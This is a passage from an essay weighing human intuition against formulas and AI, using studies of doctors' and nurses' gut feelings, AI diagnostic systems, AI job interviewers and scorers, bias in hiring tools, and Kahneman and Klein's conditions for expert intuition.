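A harder test is whether the feeling adds anything when the examination is reassuring. Doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these had a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six, and also about 44 children who had no serious infection. Taking a second look at 46 children to find two serious infections seems well worth doing. But the sensitivity of 33.3% is based on only six children, and detecting one more infection would have raised it to 50%.

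Most of the triggers were easy to explain. Doctors were more likely to have a gut feeling about children who were drowsy, did not laugh or breathed abnormally. What the parents said mattered even more than these signs. The odds of a gut feeling were about 36 times higher when parents said that this illness was different from earlier ones. The researchers had told the doctors that an unusually anxious mother might cause such a feeling, which could have inflated this result. Still, much of the doctors' intuition seems to have come from listening to someone who knew the child.

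Doctors did not always act on their gut feelings. They failed to refer nine of the 21 seriously infected children at the first visit, including four about whom they'd had a gut feeling. Senior doctors reported gut feelings less often than junior ones, and theirs were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors learn to recognize the same signs consciously and count them as part of the examination.

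Results were weaker in a hospital. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues studied 162 feverish children in an emergency department in Riga, Latvia, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection (*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, 2019).

| Doctors and patients | Seriously infected | Sensitivity | Specificity | Gut feelings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders, all children (Van den Bruel and colleagues) | 21 of 3,890 | 61.9% | 97.2% | 11% |
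| Flanders, children who did not seem seriously ill | 6 of 3,369 | 33.3% | 98.7% | 4% |
| Riga, all doctors (Urbane and colleagues) | 46 of 162 | 50.0% | 83.6% | 55% |
| Riga, certified pediatricians | 23 of 85 | 39.1% | 91.9% | 64% |
| Riga, doctors in training | 23 of 77 | 60.9% | 74.0% | 50% |

The last column looks better for Riga because serious infection was much more common there. It is fairer to compare how much a gut feeling raises the odds of serious infection, which is by a factor of about 22 in Flanders and 3 in Riga. An average person's judgment from demeanor that a speaker is lying raises the odds of a lie by a factor of only 1.2. Even in Riga, a doctor's gut feeling is much better evidence of serious infection than such a judgment is of lying.

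The two groups of Riga doctors differed partly in how readily they felt alarm. The doctors in training were alarmed about 36% of their patients and the pediatricians about 16%, so the doctors in training caught more infections but also raised more false alarms. When doctors felt that an illness would pass by itself, they were right about 44 of 46 children. In 21 of the 23 cases where a gut feeling of alarm was correct, the doctor had also noted a standard warning sign, so a good checklist might have flagged most of the same children.

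*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* reports a less encouraging result from a large study of children with respiratory infections. Doctors who had a gut feeling were more likely to prescribe antibiotics or send the child to hospital the same day, but after adjustment for other factors, there was no strong evidence that the feeling predicted a worse illness over the next 30 days. The treatment may have prevented the bad outcomes, or the feeling may have added nothing to the symptoms the doctors had already recorded, which would count against intuition. An observational study can't easily separate these possibilities.

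The opposite bias affects studies that favor gut feelings. Doctors in Flanders more often referred children who worried them, and hospital tests may have found infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

Gut feelings and formulas can also be combined. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that rules out serious infection in a child if the doctor has no gut feeling that something is wrong, the child is not short of breath, the temperature is not above 39.5°C, and the child is not between 1 and 2.5 years old with diarrhea. The rule had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%. In later tests on new patients, it caught every serious infection in general practice, though there were few, and flagged 17% of the children. It did much worse in hospital clinics and emergency departments. Using the doctor's impression as an input to a fixed rule is close to the approach that Meehl's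 work supports.

### Cancer and hospital wards

Doctors report similar feelings about adults. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, pooled four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.2 times higher when the GP had recorded a gut feeling. Of the 3,155 patients about whom a GP had recorded one, 199 (6.3%) had cancer, compared with 249 (1.7%) of the 14,265 others. More than half of the cancers were therefore in patients for whom no gut feeling was recorded.

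Some of the difference may arise because doctors test more when they have a gut feeling, and so find more cancer. In one Norwegian study, GPs investigated 89.5% of the patients they had a gut feeling about and 30.6% of the others. On the other hand, some GPs recalled that specialists had rejected gut-feeling referrals of patients who later turned out to have cancer.

Alarm is also fairly common, which limits its value. In the Spanish *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, 155 GPs reported on 1,487 patients and felt alarm in 22% of consultations. They felt it for 59% of the patients who were diagnosed with cancer within two months and missed the other 41%. Alarm felt at random in 22% of consultations would catch about 22% of cancers, so the GPs did almost three times as well as chance.

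The GPs' descriptions of what set off the feeling give some support to Chida's view of medicine. They noticed changes in how patients looked, sat or spoke, and usually had to know a patient to notice them. One described patients whose skin had turned "a magnolia colour". Friedemann Smith and colleagues point out that such cues rarely reach the medical record, so researchers can't study them. An AI system that works only from the record can't use them either. Unlike in Flanders, experience helped in one of the studies they reviewed. Among patients referred on a gut feeling, 43% of those referred by GPs with more than 15 years' experience had cancer, compared with 26% of those referred by less experienced GPs.

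The most impressive figures come from nurses. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four wards of an American teaching hospital to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, at the start of a shift and whenever it changed. They collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift). The ratings predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours with an AUC of 0.92, higher than those of most published early warning scores, which use vital signs and similar data. Reviewers who did not know the nurses' ratings agreed that the patient was deteriorating in 77% of the 492 cases nurses had flagged. The figure was 68% for nurses with less than a year of experience and 79% for the rest.

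The AUC of 0.92 probably overstates the nurses' accuracy somewhat. A worried nurse nearly always called a doctor or other clinician, and that call could lead to the transfer the worry was supposed to predict. The figures for early warning scores came from other studies with different patients. Transfers were so rare that even at the highest level of worry, only about 6% of patients per day went to intensive care, but that is still 38 times the usual rate and a good reason to check on the patient.

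Nurses may also worry before a patient's vital signs change. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, found that nurses often described this, but nearly all of its evidence was retrospective, and people who know that a patient collapsed may wrongly remember having been worried. Even so, hospital early warning systems often include nurses' worry as a reason to call for help, according to Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) in *When Nurses Worry*.

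Combining cues is the weak one of the three abilities, though the gap in medicine is small. Alarm is a useful reason to check again, but its absence is poor evidence that a patient is well. Gathering cues has had the least direct testing, though both formulas and gut feelings depend on it. The medical version of the objection to AI is therefore much stronger when it concerns noticing things about a patient than when it concerns weighing them.

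### AI alone against doctors alone

Most comparisons of AI with doctors test how well each reasons from written information. A 2025 meta-analysis by Takita and colleagues pooled 83 studies of generative AI, mostly from when GPT-4 was the leading model. The AI models averaged 52% accuracy in diagnosis. They did not differ significantly from doctors overall but did worse than expert doctors. The studies' cases and formats varied too much to say in general whether doctors and models saw the same information. The result is now mainly of historical interest because later models have done considerably better.

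*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, two models from late 2024. The most realistic of its six experiments used the records of 76 patients from the emergency room of a Boston hospital. The o1 model and two senior internal medicine doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after the emergency doctor's evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors graded the lists without being told who had written them, and could rarely guess.

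The model's advantage over the two doctors was greatest at the nurse's first assessment, when the least information was available. Its list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 67.1% of patients (51), compared with 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38) for the doctors. By admission the gap had narrowed, with 81.6% for the model and 78.9% and 69.7% for the doctors, and was no longer statistically significant.

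The doctors and the model saw the same information. According to the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), both first received the nurse's note, the main complaint and the vital signs, and later the treating doctor's findings on examination. So the experiment was a fair test of combining cues, and the doctors did worse than the model, much as Meehl would have expected. Like the 2023 experiment with written case descriptions, it did not test gathering cues, since the two doctors could not see the patients themselves. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that both sides worked only from text, and that doctors routinely use other information, such as how distressed a patient sounds.

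The journal version dropped "superhuman" from the title, and some of its other results are less one-sided. On five cases about how to treat a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, while doctors with ordinary reference material had scored 34% in an earlier study. On six diagnostic cases it scored about 20 points higher than such doctors, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. It was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses most dangerous to miss. In another experiment, 553 doctors and other practitioners had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. Their estimates for the same case varied much more than the models' did, and this kind of inconsistency allows a formula to outperform clinicians.

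Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, sees the emergency-room result as proof that the models' diagnostic skill holds up on real clinical data, but not that using them improves care (Narang, 2026). He also said that the model would probably have been less impressive with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026).

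A newer system, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, has a much larger lead. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts accuracy at about 83% for the system and 36% for doctors who could look things up, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of three likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the others' current view. The remaining two watch costs and check the work.

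One case was a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone concentrated on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's history of stomach bypass surgery and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed scurvy.

In a step-by-step test like this one, a doctor and an AI system start with the same case but can end up with different information, because each learns only what they ask for. The test therefore covers one part of gathering cues, knowing what to ask and which tests to order, but not noticing something nobody asked about. The doctors were also generalists facing cases they might normally send to a specialist.

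Some comparisons don't use the same cases for both sides. A round-up in Medical Economics describes one in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors, who reviewed 302 of those cases, scored 15.9%. The different case sets probably don't explain all of a gap that large, but they make its exact size unreliable.

AI systems can also question patients. In another comparison in the same round-up, an AI system was rated favorably 97% of the time for drawing out patients' complaints and 85% of the time for taking a medical history, while doctors were rated favorably 50% of the time for each. If this holds for real patients, it undermines the idea that gathering information is a job for humans, at least when patients can put the information into words. But The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis*, which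 covers studies of Google's AMIE and a German system called Mira, notes that all the patients were simulated and communicated only by text. Doctors therefore couldn't use visual signs such as posture or skin color.

AMIE has since talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Ferrera et al., 2026), it took histories from people with urgent care appointments at an academic medical center, then presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor or other provider. Patients were highly satisfied, and their attitudes toward AI improved after the conversation. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) identifies the center as Beth Israel Deaconess.

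The researchers also compared AMIE's clinical reasoning with that of the primary care providers, but the providers had more information because they saw the patients in person and could hear from them what AMIE had suggested. Every patient used AMIE, so there was no comparison group receiving ordinary care. The study supports the claim that such a system can safely take a history under supervision, but it can't show whether AMIE would have missed the frightened patient looking at the ground. Microsoft plans its own study with a US medical center, in which real patients will talk directly to MAI-DxO.

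## Judging job candidates by interview

Employers can check their judgments of people more easily than courts can. A judge rarely learns for certain whether a witness lied, but a company can compare a new hire's interview score with how well they later do the job. Decades of such comparisons show that how well an interview predicts job performance depends heavily on how the interviewer runs it.

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores the answers on a set scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful as the conversation goes on and forms an overall impression instead of scoring the answers. College Recruiter's advice to look for "intangibles" on camera is much closer to the unstructured kind.

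### How well interviews predict job performance

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put the average validity of structured interviews at 0.42 and that of unstructured interviews at 0.19, repeating estimates from their 2022 review. Structured interviews ranked first among the roughly two dozen selection methods they compared, ahead of job knowledge tests (0.40), work samples (0.33) and tests of general mental ability (0.31). Unstructured interviews ranked well down the list, though above years of experience (0.07).

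These figures are easier to grasp as a choice between two people. Suppose an employer picks two applicants at random, interviews both and hires the one with the higher score. If interview scores and job performance jointly follow a bell curve, the chance of hiring the better performer is:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(validity)/π

This gives 64% for a structured interview and 56% for an unstructured one, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The 56% is close to the figure for lie detection, where a random lie seems less truthful than a random true statement about 57% of the time. The calculation assumes that the employer knows nothing else about the two applicants. Its results are also too high for two finalists, who have passed earlier rounds and are usually more alike than two random applicants.

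In a widely cited 1998 review, Schmidt and Hunter had given much higher figures, 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Most of the dispute over the old and new estimates concerns range restriction, which occurs when the people in a study differ less from one another than the full pool of applicants does. Suppose a company interviews 100 applicants and hires the 20 with the highest scores. Researchers can then measure job performance only for those 20, whose interview scores are all high and differ little. If the interview has a validity of 0.42 among all 100 applicants, the correlation among the 20 will be only about 0.21. Researchers therefore adjust the figure upward.

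The adjustment is right for studies like this, but in about 80% of studies, researchers interview people who already work at the company and compare the scores with their current performance. The company hired these people by some other method, so their interview scores usually vary almost as widely as applicants' scores would. Earlier reviews took the size of the adjustment from studies of applicants and applied it to every study. In the example above, the same adjustment would wrongly turn a true validity of 0.21 into 0.42. Sackett and colleagues adjusted for range restriction only where they had a sound basis for estimating it.

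Oh, Le and Roth object that range restriction can matter among current employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but calculate that it makes much difference only if the company originally hired people by a method very similar to the interview and took no more than about one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that the average study meets both conditions. That seems right, but they made no adjustment when in doubt, so the true averages could be somewhat higher than 0.42 and 0.19.

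| Kind of interview | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate | Middle 80% of settings | Better of two candidates picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 | 64% (56% to 73%) |
| Unstructured | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 | 56% (50% to 63%) |

The ranges in the table matter as much as the averages. A structured interview near the bottom of its range is no better than an average unstructured one. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, point out that structured interviews vary more than any other leading method, and they want researchers to focus less on raising the average and more on reducing the variation.

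They suggest several causes. Designers can choose from as many as 18 elements of structure and use six on average, so two "structured" interviews may have little in common. Some interviewers rate each answer separately, while others wait until the end. When asked about a time they dealt with an angry client, one candidate may describe their best day at work and another a typical one. Candidates also have to recall a good example and organize its details almost at once, which is hard for many people under stress. A lively talker may outscore a quieter candidate who would be the better tax accountant. Researchers have not yet measured how much each cause contributes.

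An employer can combine the interview with other selection methods. When Sackett and colleagues combined six common methods in a formula, the structured interview received the largest weight, and the combination reached a validity of 0.61. A formula with that validity would pick the better of two random candidates about 71% of the time. Human judgment can be a valuable input to a formula, as the doctor's gut feeling is in the rule for seriously ill children.

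### Why free conversation adds so little

*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested whether unstructured interviews can make predictions worse. In the study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, each interviewer learned the student's earlier grade average, and that it was the best statistical predictor of later grades at the university.

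The researchers divided the interviewers into three groups. One group could ask anything, and the other two could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. In one of these two groups, the student answered honestly throughout. In the other, the student secretly switched to random answers after a break halfway through, saying yes if the first letters of the last two words in the question came from the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise.

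Predictions made after an interview had a correlation of 0.31 with the students' actual grades. If the interviewers had just repeated each student's earlier grade average, which they had in front of them, the correlation would have been 0.65. Most interviewers also predicted the grades of a student they had not interviewed, and the correlation for those predictions was 0.61, so the interviews had made their predictions considerably worse.

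Random answers did not reduce accuracy further. The correlation was 0.42 for interviewers who heard random answers, 0.20 for those who heard honest answers to two-choice questions, and 0.29 for those who could ask anything, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Interviewers who heard random answers also did not find the interview less useful. Their average agreement that it had provided valuable information was 3.31 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.00 and 3.12 in the other two groups.

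Those interviewers had heard ten minutes of honest answers before the break, which could explain part of their confidence. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews, half of which had random answers from start to finish. They rated both kinds as about equally informative. Even after learning that half of the recordings were random, they judged 19 of the 32 random ones to be genuine. Their predictions were about as accurate for students they had watched (a correlation of 0.28) as for students they had not (0.26). In a third experiment, 57% of 169 students said they would rather have a random interview than none when predicting someone's grades.

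Dana and colleagues propose two explanations. One is dilution, in which irrelevant details lead people to give less weight to the few facts that matter. The other is sensemaking, the ability to build a coherent story from almost any answers. An interviewer who hears something unexpected can revise the story, or keep asking questions until the answers fit. Dana and colleagues describe a job candidate who thought she had arrived five minutes early and got the job on the spot. One of the interviewers later praised her for staying composed even though she had arrived 25 minutes late. Nobody on the panel had asked her about it. She had been given the wrong time and was calm because she did not know she was late.

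The evidence that interviews can reduce accuracy is weaker than the evidence that random answers can produce confident impressions. The first experiment used only five interviewees, and the participants were students rather than recruiters. Employers also rarely have a predictor as good as earlier grades are for later grades. But Scientific American describes a similar test by Kausel and colleagues in which hiring managers tried to pick the better of two real airline employees. All the managers saw the employees' scores on tests of intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw interview scores. The researchers concluded that information from unstructured interviews can hurt hiring decisions.

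Dana and colleagues recount that in 1979 a new law forced a medical school in Houston to admit, late in the season, 50 more applicants whom it had already rejected, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. By the end of medical school and a further year of training, these students had done about as well as those the school had accepted first. Employers can seldom check their judgments this way, because they normally don't see how rejected candidates would have performed.

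Someone could still defend free conversation as a way to discover rare but decisive facts that no one thought to ask about. Low average validity does not rule this out, since an interviewer might accept several small mistakes to avoid one terrible hire. But this defense requires evidence that interviewers recognize such facts when they hear them, and people who find random answers informative may also raise many false alarms.

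Interviews can therefore work. A good structured interview is among the best tools an employer has, and a person can run and score it. The free-form impression fails, although it is the part of interviewing that people most often praise as a human gift. For recruiters, premise 2 of the objection to AI holds mainly when they follow a script and a scoring scale. Software can also follow a script, so the more an interview relies on structure, the weaker the case that only a person can conduct it.

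### AI as the interviewer

The largest test so far was in the Philippines, where the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions hires customer service staff for American and European companies. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 67,000 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent used a language model to hold a spoken conversation and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics and left room for follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills.

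A human recruiter made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and the test scores, so the experiment tested how well AI gathers information from people, not how well it decides whom to hire. Both groups had structured interviews, so the experiment also did not compare AI interviews with unstructured human ones.

Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer and 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a relative increase of 12%. The share of applicants who started work was 18% higher with the AI interviewer (6.62% against 5.63%), and the share who started and stayed at least a month was 17% higher (5.42% against 4.62%). In a survey, 48% of the firm's recruiters had predicted lower retention after AI interviews, and only 13% had predicted higher retention.

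More offers would mean little if recruiters had merely become more lenient. They scored AI-interviewed applicants higher, but the ratings are not quite comparable because recruiters rated their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other. If the extra offers had gone to unsuitable people, more of the new employees should have left early, but among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of the human group. However, a month is a short time, and these figures don't show how well the employees did their jobs.

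The newer version, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), partly fills this gap. It again reports 12% more offers, along with more job starts and better retention, and finds no decline in the productivity of the people hired. It attributes these results to the AI's interviews being more consistent than the recruiters' while still adapting to each applicant. In the 2025 version, half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Some of that difference may reflect good judgment by the recruiters, who more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed to meet a requirement. Still, the explanation fits the other evidence that inconsistency is a large part of the problem with human judgment.

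The AI interviewer had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI. Applicants also found it less natural. Even so, 78% of those who had a choice chose the AI. They had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person.

These were short interviews for entry-level jobs in an industry with very high turnover. Jabarian himself thinks voice AI is currently best suited to structured interviews for roles with many applicants, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* He took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment ended, although the firm had no part in the analysis. Nobody has shown that an AI interviewer would do as well when a company is hiring a head of department, has few candidates and may need to persuade the best one to join.

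### AI as the judge of an interview

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI scores interviews. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to an asynchronous interview, in which applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer. A small group got a live video interview with a person, and a control group only had to confirm that they were still interested.

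Recorded interviews made many applicants drop out. In the control group, 85% of applicants continued, compared with 68% of those invited to a live interview and 40% of those invited to record their answers. Even among applicants with résumé scores in the top tenth, 44% continued in the recorded group, compared with 92% in the control group. Telling applicants that AI rather than people would evaluate them lowered completion by only about three percentage points, which could be chance, so the prospect of an AI judge was not the main reason. In a separate survey experiment, people thought recorded interviews were less fair than live ones and that an employer using them had invited more competitors.

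AI interviews that follow up on answers can also lose applicants. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which only about a quarter of the people invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it. The paper notes that finishing such an interview may show that a candidate really wants the job. An employer could then mistake the effect of this self-selection for the AI's skill.

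Avery and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing judges by having people and AI score the same 1,019 completed interviews. Four professional evaluators watched or listened to the recordings, while a commercial AI tool scored only transcripts. Both used the same criteria, such as communication and adaptability. About a year after the candidates applied, the researchers looked them up on LinkedIn.

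Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the human scores. When the researchers put both scores into one model, the human score added almost nothing, though the difference between the two fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither score was a good predictor. The AI's scores explained 2% of the variation in who found a new job (a correlation of about 0.14), and the human scores explained 0.6% (about 0.08).

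Those correlations are not comparable with the 0.42 for structured interviews, because finding a new job is a poor measure of job performance. Someone who stays in an excellent job counts as a failure, and a good candidate may fail to find work for reasons unrelated to ability. The AI tool's scores might also partly predict which applicants similar software elsewhere will rate highly, since more than 60% of the Fortune 100 use the interview platform that supplied the tool.

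The comparison is still some evidence against the view that seeing and hearing a candidate gives people an advantage. The human evaluators could hear the candidates, and often see them, but predicted no better than software that had only the words. Lie detection research that compared transcripts with recordings found much the same.

The AI tool had learned from more than 125,000 earlier interviews, each rated by two or three human experts. Like a formula modeled on specialists, it could outperform the people it learned from by being more consistent. The human evaluators' scores for later answers correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first answer, which suggests that first impressions affected the later scores. For the AI, these correlations were between 0.49 and 0.56. The human scores also became less predictive as the working day went on. There were only four evaluators, all from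 one recruitment firm, so these patterns may not hold for recruiters in general.

### Bias in AI hiring tools

Consistency is harmful if a tool favors the wrong people. A biased manager affects one company's applicants, while a biased program used by many companies can shut the same people out of all of them. A tool that learns from past ratings or hiring decisions can also learn the prejudices behind them.

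In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, the AI scored women and underrepresented minorities (mostly Black and Hispanic applicants) higher than the human evaluators did. Men were 59% of the people interviewed, 63% of the top tenth by human score and 42% of the top tenth by AI score. Underrepresented minorities were 32% of the people interviewed, 30% of the top tenth by human score and 42% of the top tenth by AI score.

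We can't tell from these figures whether the AI corrected a human bias. The humans' shortlist was closer to the makeup of the applicants, and nobody knows what share of the best candidates were women. Avery and colleagues found that the scores predicted later success about equally well for men and women and across ethnic groups, but scores can do that and still be slightly too high for everyone in one group. The recorded format also worked against women, who were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete the interview, so a company that adopted both recorded interviews and AI scoring could lose some women before the AI scored them.

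In a survey from the voice experiment, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by an AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. This is somewhat encouraging, but only about 14% of the applicants Jabarian and Henkel surveyed responded, and applicants may not notice discrimination by a polite program.

Evidence on other hiring tools is less reassuring. Avery and colleagues describe research on bias in AI résumé screening as mixed, with some studies finding that these systems copy or amplify human prejudice and others finding that they make hiring more diverse. An employer that checks only a tool's overall results may miss such problems. For example, a system could select men and women at equal rates overall and still turn away most women over 50.

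*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) examined 40 representative works on AI recruitment, from early job-matching systems to software agents that search for candidates. None of them showed that AI can safely make the final hiring decision, and none tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

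## When human intuition can be trusted

A nurse's worry about a patient, a recruiter's impression of a candidate and a judge's reading of a witness's face differ greatly in accuracy, but they probably feel much alike, because each comes to mind without any reasoning the person could report. Anyone deciding how far to trust an intuition needs a test that does not depend on how it feels.

### Two conditions for skill

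Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying experts, such as firefighting commanders, whose quick decisions usually turn out well. When they worked together on *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they expected to disagree on many issues but found that they agreed on most.

Both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing much the same thing as a child who can tell a dog from a cat.

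If intuition works by recognizing learned cues, it can be skilled only under two conditions. First, the situation must contain cues that are regularly related to whatever the person is judging, even if the person can't name them. Second, the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The cues don't have to be perfectly reliable. Poker players, for example, can become highly skilled even though good bets often lose.

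These conditions help explain why professionals so often lose to simple formulas even though other research finds that people judge well in everyday life, a question that *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* leaves open. Many professions lack the regular cues and quick corrections that are plentiful in everyday life. According to Larrick and Feiler in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

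| Who judges what | Regular cues? | Practice with prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter: whether a building will collapse | Yes | Yes, for familiar kinds of fire |
| Chess player: which move is best | Yes | Yes |
| Trial judge: whether a witness is lying, from demeanor | Hardly any | No |
| Emergency nurse: how ill a patient is | Yes | Partly |
| Recruiter: how well a candidate will do the job, from free conversation | Some, but weak | Rarely |

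Chess players meet both conditions most fully. By one estimate, a master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 board patterns, learned over about a decade of serious play. Fire commanders rely on a similar store of experience. Klein found that they usually think of only one plan, imagine how it would work in the building in front of them, and change or drop it if they foresee a problem. Their skill does not extend to fires nobody has had practice with, such as one in a skyscraper after unexpected damage to the heat shielding on its supports.

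Kahneman and Klein discuss nurses in neonatal intensive care, some of whom could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and worked out a list of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the list to train new nurses. An emergency nurse has similarly informative cues but less complete feedback. If a patient collapses in the waiting room, the nurse finds out at once, but may never hear about one who goes home and collapses there.

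Even if judges found out the next day whether each witness had lied, they would have little to learn from, because lying produces such faint signs. Recruiters have more to learn from. Structured interviews predict job performance fairly well, so candidates' answers must contain useful cues. A company could help its recruiters learn those cues by telling them how each new hire performed.

Kahneman and Klein also draw on a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who sorted occupations by how well their experienced members perform. Livestock judges, test pilots and accountants did well, while court judges, personnel selectors and stockbrokers did badly. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were expert in only some of their tasks. Kahneman and Klein think this mix is normal, and it fits the evidence that doctors' sense that something is wrong is more impressive than their ability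 to combine facts into a prediction.

The theory can become circular, because whenever experts do well, we can say that their environment must have had regular cues. Kahneman and Klein concede that regularity can be hard to judge in advance. Until Philip Tetlock tested experienced political experts, for example, it was not obvious that they would forecast distant events no better than newspaper readers. We can avoid the circularity when the task is judging whether witnesses are lying, because researchers have measured the cues to lying separately from people's ability to use them.

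### Why confidence survives without skill

As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and watched them in field tests. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each one and could foresee how they would do. The officer school later reported that the assessments had predicted almost nothing, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. He named this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

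Part of the explanation is that an answer comes to mind even when people lack the skill to judge. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at age four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. They have answered the easier question of how remarkable Julie was as a child and converted that answer into a grade. Early reading is only loosely related to university grades, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average for all students. A recruiter who predicts job performance from how impressive someone was in conversation may be doing the same thing.

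When an intuitive answer is a guess, nothing marks it as one. Confidence depends largely on whether the information fits together, so a few weak facts that are consistent with each other can make someone very sure. This is also why the students in the experiments by Dana and colleagues could find random interview answers informative.

Many decision-makers rarely get the feedback that should correct these mistakes. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants would do well in a job, and that a recruiter chooses 20 of the 100 with judgment no better than chance. About 12 of the 20 will do well, so the recruiter sees mostly successes and can blame the eight or so failures on bad luck. About 48 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well, but the recruiter never finds out.

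Judges get even less feedback. When a judge disbelieves a witness, the ruling settles the case without revealing who told the truth. An appeal rarely helps, because appeal courts usually defer to the trial judge on whether a witness is credible.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He would check by feeling the patient's tongue, and since he didn't wash his hands, he spread the disease he was predicting, which must have made his intuition seem accurate. Similarly, an interviewer who dislikes a candidate could ask colder questions and get worse answers as a result.

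Clear feedback seems to teach people not only a skill but also its limits. Klein's experts, such as weather forecasters and engineers, usually resist giving opinions outside their own area. Financial analysts and psychotherapists are at greater risk of overconfidence, because they get ample feedback on short-term judgments but hardly any on long-term ones. A judge's or recruiter's confidence is therefore poor evidence that their judgment is right. The cues they had and how often they have learned they were wrong are a better guide.

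### The broken leg

Kahneman and Klein agree that formulas tend to beat people where cues are weak, partly because formulas can detect faint patterns that people tend to miss. Meehl, who did more than anyone to establish this, also made the best-known argument for human discretion. Suppose a formula that is usually right about such things predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula.

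The formula has no entry for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it, and no one can list every such fact in advance. The example also lends some support to an older objection by the psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes. Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. Everyone is unique, though, so an observer should depart from the 80% only if they know something about this delinquent that makes it a bad guide.

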